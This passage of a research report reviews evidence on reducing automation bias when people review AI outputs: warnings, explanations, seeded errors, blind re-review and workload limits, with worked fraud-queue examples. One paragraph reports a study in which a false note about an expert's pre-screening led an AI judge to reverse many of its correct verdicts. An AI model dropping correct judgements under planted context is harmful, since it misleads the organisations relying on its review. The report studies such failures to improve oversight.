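A warning should make reviewers less ready to accept an automated output. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants decided whether a tissue sample was diseased by judging whether it had more dark or light cells. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of cells.

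| Experiment | Warning | Errors on the ten samples, warned | Errors, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 3 (243 people online) | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

Another group in the first experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which means the same as 20% being wrong. They made errors on 20% of the ten samples. The wording may therefore matter, but the difference between 13% and 20% could be due to chance.

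The third experiment added a group who worked without the AI, and they made errors on 4% of the same samples. The AI's advice therefore raised the error rate by 31 percentage points among people who got no warning and by 28 among those who did, so the warning prevented only 3 points of the increase.

Ignorance of the AI's mistakes does not explain this. Most participants who had used the AI reported noticing errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. A general warning that some outputs are wrong doesn't help people work out which ones.

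Vicente and Matute also switched the AI off and had everyone continue alone. People who had used it without a warning made errors on 24% of samples of the same type, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, but the difference between 24% and 15% was not statistically significant, so the evidence for this is weak.

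Warnings did not clearly help professionals either. In a study by Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, some radiologists watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI before they read mammograms. The video had no measurable effect on their errors. The study divided 92 radiologists among seven groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

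A warning takes almost no effort to add, and in Vicente and Matute's first experiment it did not make people noticeably worse at using correct advice. The main danger is that an organisation will rely on the warning alone.

### Explanations

An explanation shows the reviewer what an output is based on. This should help reviewers be more selective about which outputs influence them, because they can discount an output when they see that the reason for it is poor. But an explanation adds no new evidence about the case.

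Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025). They found that explanations may make users more accepting of a system but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Some explanations may increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together.

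Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation: a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that supposedly led to the AI's suggestion, and a chart of features such as the shape of a lump and the patient's age. Neither reduced the radiologists' errors. Across the whole study, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. They opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

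Pesapane and colleagues got a much better result: with heatmaps, their radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often. The rate was 18% instead of 36% when they saw the advice before making their own judgment, and 17% instead of 34% when they saw it after. The least experienced radiologists improved the most.

The benefit may be smaller in a clinic. The six radiologists always used the heatmaps last, after reading the same 200 mammograms twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also created the errors artificially by changing the AI's category, while the heatmaps came from the model itself. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, a radiologist might have seen a high-risk category beside a map that showed nothing alarming, and noticed the mismatch. When a real model makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may draw attention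 to the wrong place. Pesapane warns that a confident algorithm can "make an error more persuasive", although the heatmaps in this experiment had the opposite effect.

### The effort of disagreeing

A reviewer has less practical authority to disagree if rejecting an output takes more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one.

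The workers with the extra task made fewer corrections, accepting more wrong figures but rejecting fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for the workers' characteristics. Making disagreement easier would therefore have produced more overrides without making the review more accurate. It could still be worthwhile where missing an error does much more harm than a needless override.

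Another option is to require a written reason whether reviewers accept or override an alert, so that agreeing no longer saves time. Beck and colleagues did not test this. Romeo and Conti offer indirect support, since they conclude that people who put more effort into verification are less likely to accept an AI's wrong recommendations. But a reviewer can paste the same sentence into every case. If a reason takes three minutes to write, a team with 1,000 alerts a day would spend 50 hours a day on reasons. If the team required reasons only for overrides, and overrode 5% of alerts, it would spend two and a half hours. Asking for reasons on a random sample of cases, chosen after the decision, would take less time than requiring them for every alert and would still apply equally to both choices.

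### Seeded errors and blind re-review

Seeding errors is a way to measure how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes. It might also improve the review, because people who regularly come across errors have a reason to keep looking for them.

Suppose a bank plants 200 wrong outputs in its fraud queue over a year, and the analysts catch 120. The detection rate is 60%, and the margin of error is:

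1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.068

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 53% to 67%. It accounts only for chance and is useful only if the planted errors resemble the software's real ones.

Beck and colleagues' results show how much the choice of errors can matter. Their workers caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that were wrong under the rules for the task. Suppose the bank's analysts catch obvious and subtle errors at these two rates. They would then make the 120 catches if the test set held 114 obvious and 86 subtle errors. If nine in ten of the software's real errors are subtle, the analysts catch only about 36% of them, far below the bottom of the interval.

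The bank could make the test more realistic by copying mistakes the software has made before. But it knows only about the mistakes that someone discovered, so the ones that are hardest to detect will be missing. The test should also include both wrong all-clears and false alarms.

The planted cases must also look real to analysts, who may read more carefully if they know they are being tested. A made-up customer with no purchase history, for example, would reveal the test. Dror and Wertheim showed with fingerprint examiners that test cases can be disguised.

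Planting too many errors can change how analysts work, even if the errors are well disguised. If the software makes 100 real errors in 20,000 cases, planting another 200 triples the number analysts come across. The research on rare targets suggests that they would then catch a larger share of the errors. A one-off audit would therefore overstate their usual performance, while a permanent programme might improve it.

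An average catch rate can hide large differences between analysts. If ten analysts each receive 20 planted errors, five of them might catch 18 each and the other five only 6 each. The average is 60%, but errors in cases that go to the second five are much more likely to be missed.

Reviewing the 200 planted errors would take analysts about 17 hours at five minutes per case, not counting the time needed to prepare the errors. The bank would also have to intercept each decision before it affected a real customer.

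In blind re-review, a second analyst judges a random sample of finished cases without seeing the software's output or the first analyst's decision. This judgement is independent in order and influence, and the sample contains real errors in their natural proportions. But if the software is wrong in 5% of cases, the bank would need about 333 hours to re-review the 4,000 cases required to find about 200 errors. The two analysts may also make the same mistakes.

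A second AI could re-review cases more cheaply, but showing it an earlier verdict can undermine its independence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found that a false note about an expert's pre-screening led an AI judge to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts, even though it could check the evidence itself. The second AI should therefore not see the first one's output, and the organisation would still need to measure whether the two make the same errors.

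### Evidence the software did not use

A reviewer with new evidence can correct errors that rereading the original evidence could not reveal. In the earlier example, 90 of the 585 flagged payments are fraudulent and 495 are honest. Suppose the bank phones each customer on a number it has held for years, customers confirm 90% of the honest payments, and criminals get false confirmations for 10% of the fraudulent ones.

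| Result of the call | Honest payments | Frauds | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | about 445 | 9 | 2% |
| Not confirmed | about 50 | 81 | 62% |

If the bank approves the confirmed payments and refuses the rest, it refuses about 50 honest customers instead of 495 and still stops 81 of the 90 frauds. At five minutes each, the calls would take about 49 hours.

The field studies support this remedy, but none tested it by randomly giving extra evidence to some reviewers and withholding it from others. Senior readers in Scotland used earlier mammograms to dismiss many of the AI's flags, and child protection workers had reports that the models lacked. More information can also do harm if it repeats what the software used or is irrelevant, as the random criminal records were in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment.

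### Workload and accountability

Limiting reviewers' workload should give them time to exercise their authority. Romeo and Conti identify mental overload as an important cause of automation bias, particularly when an output is hard to verify. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists working without a countdown moved less towards the AI's estimates but abandoned just as many correct judgements.

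Giving people more time may not help if they spend it on the wrong things. Radiologists in the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues were more accurate on mammograms that took them longer than average. But they took an average of 113 seconds when they followed the AI in overrating how suspicious a breast was, compared with 79 seconds overall. The radiologists chose their own pace, so the study can't show what a longer time limit would do.

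For a team with 1,000 alerts a day, raising the review time per alert from two minutes to five would add 50 hours of work a day, enough for about six more analysts on eight-hour shifts. The team could instead review fewer alerts, but it would have to trust the software to close the others.

Dratsch has suggested, according to RSNA, that making reviewers feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias, but this was not a finding from the mammography experiment. The effect would depend on what managers hold reviewers accountable for. Blaming them only for missed fraud would encourage needless refusals, while requiring them to show what they checked would give them a reason to examine the evidence. Rewarding accuracy may not be enough. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a chance at a 75 pence bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful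 difference, though a larger bonus might have worked.

### Ranking the evidence

This ranking lists the remedies with the strongest evidence first. It gives more weight to controlled trials and to studies of professional reviewers.

| Remedy | Sense of independence | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement before output | Order, influence | Several experiments, some with professionals; people usually follow the software less, but are not reliably more accurate |
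| Evidence the software lacked | Information | Field studies of professionals, without a trial that isolates the effect |
| Warnings | Influence | Clear benefit in two of three experiments with laypeople; none found among radiologists |
| Explanations | Influence | One small positive study of radiologists, against a larger one and a meta-analysis that found no benefit |
| Workload limits | Authority | Less movement towards the AI without a countdown, but as many correct judgements abandoned |
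| Easier disagreement | Authority | One large experiment; more overrides, but no gain in accuracy |
| Reasons for both choices | Authority | Argument alone |
| Seeded errors and blind re-review | Error correlation, influence | Sound as measurements; argument alone as ways to improve review |
| Accountability | Authority | Argument alone |

Ranking by likely benefit might change the order. New evidence could prevent far more errors than an early judgement based on the same data the software used. An organisation could test this by phoning customers about a randomly chosen half of its flagged payments and comparing the errors in the two halves.
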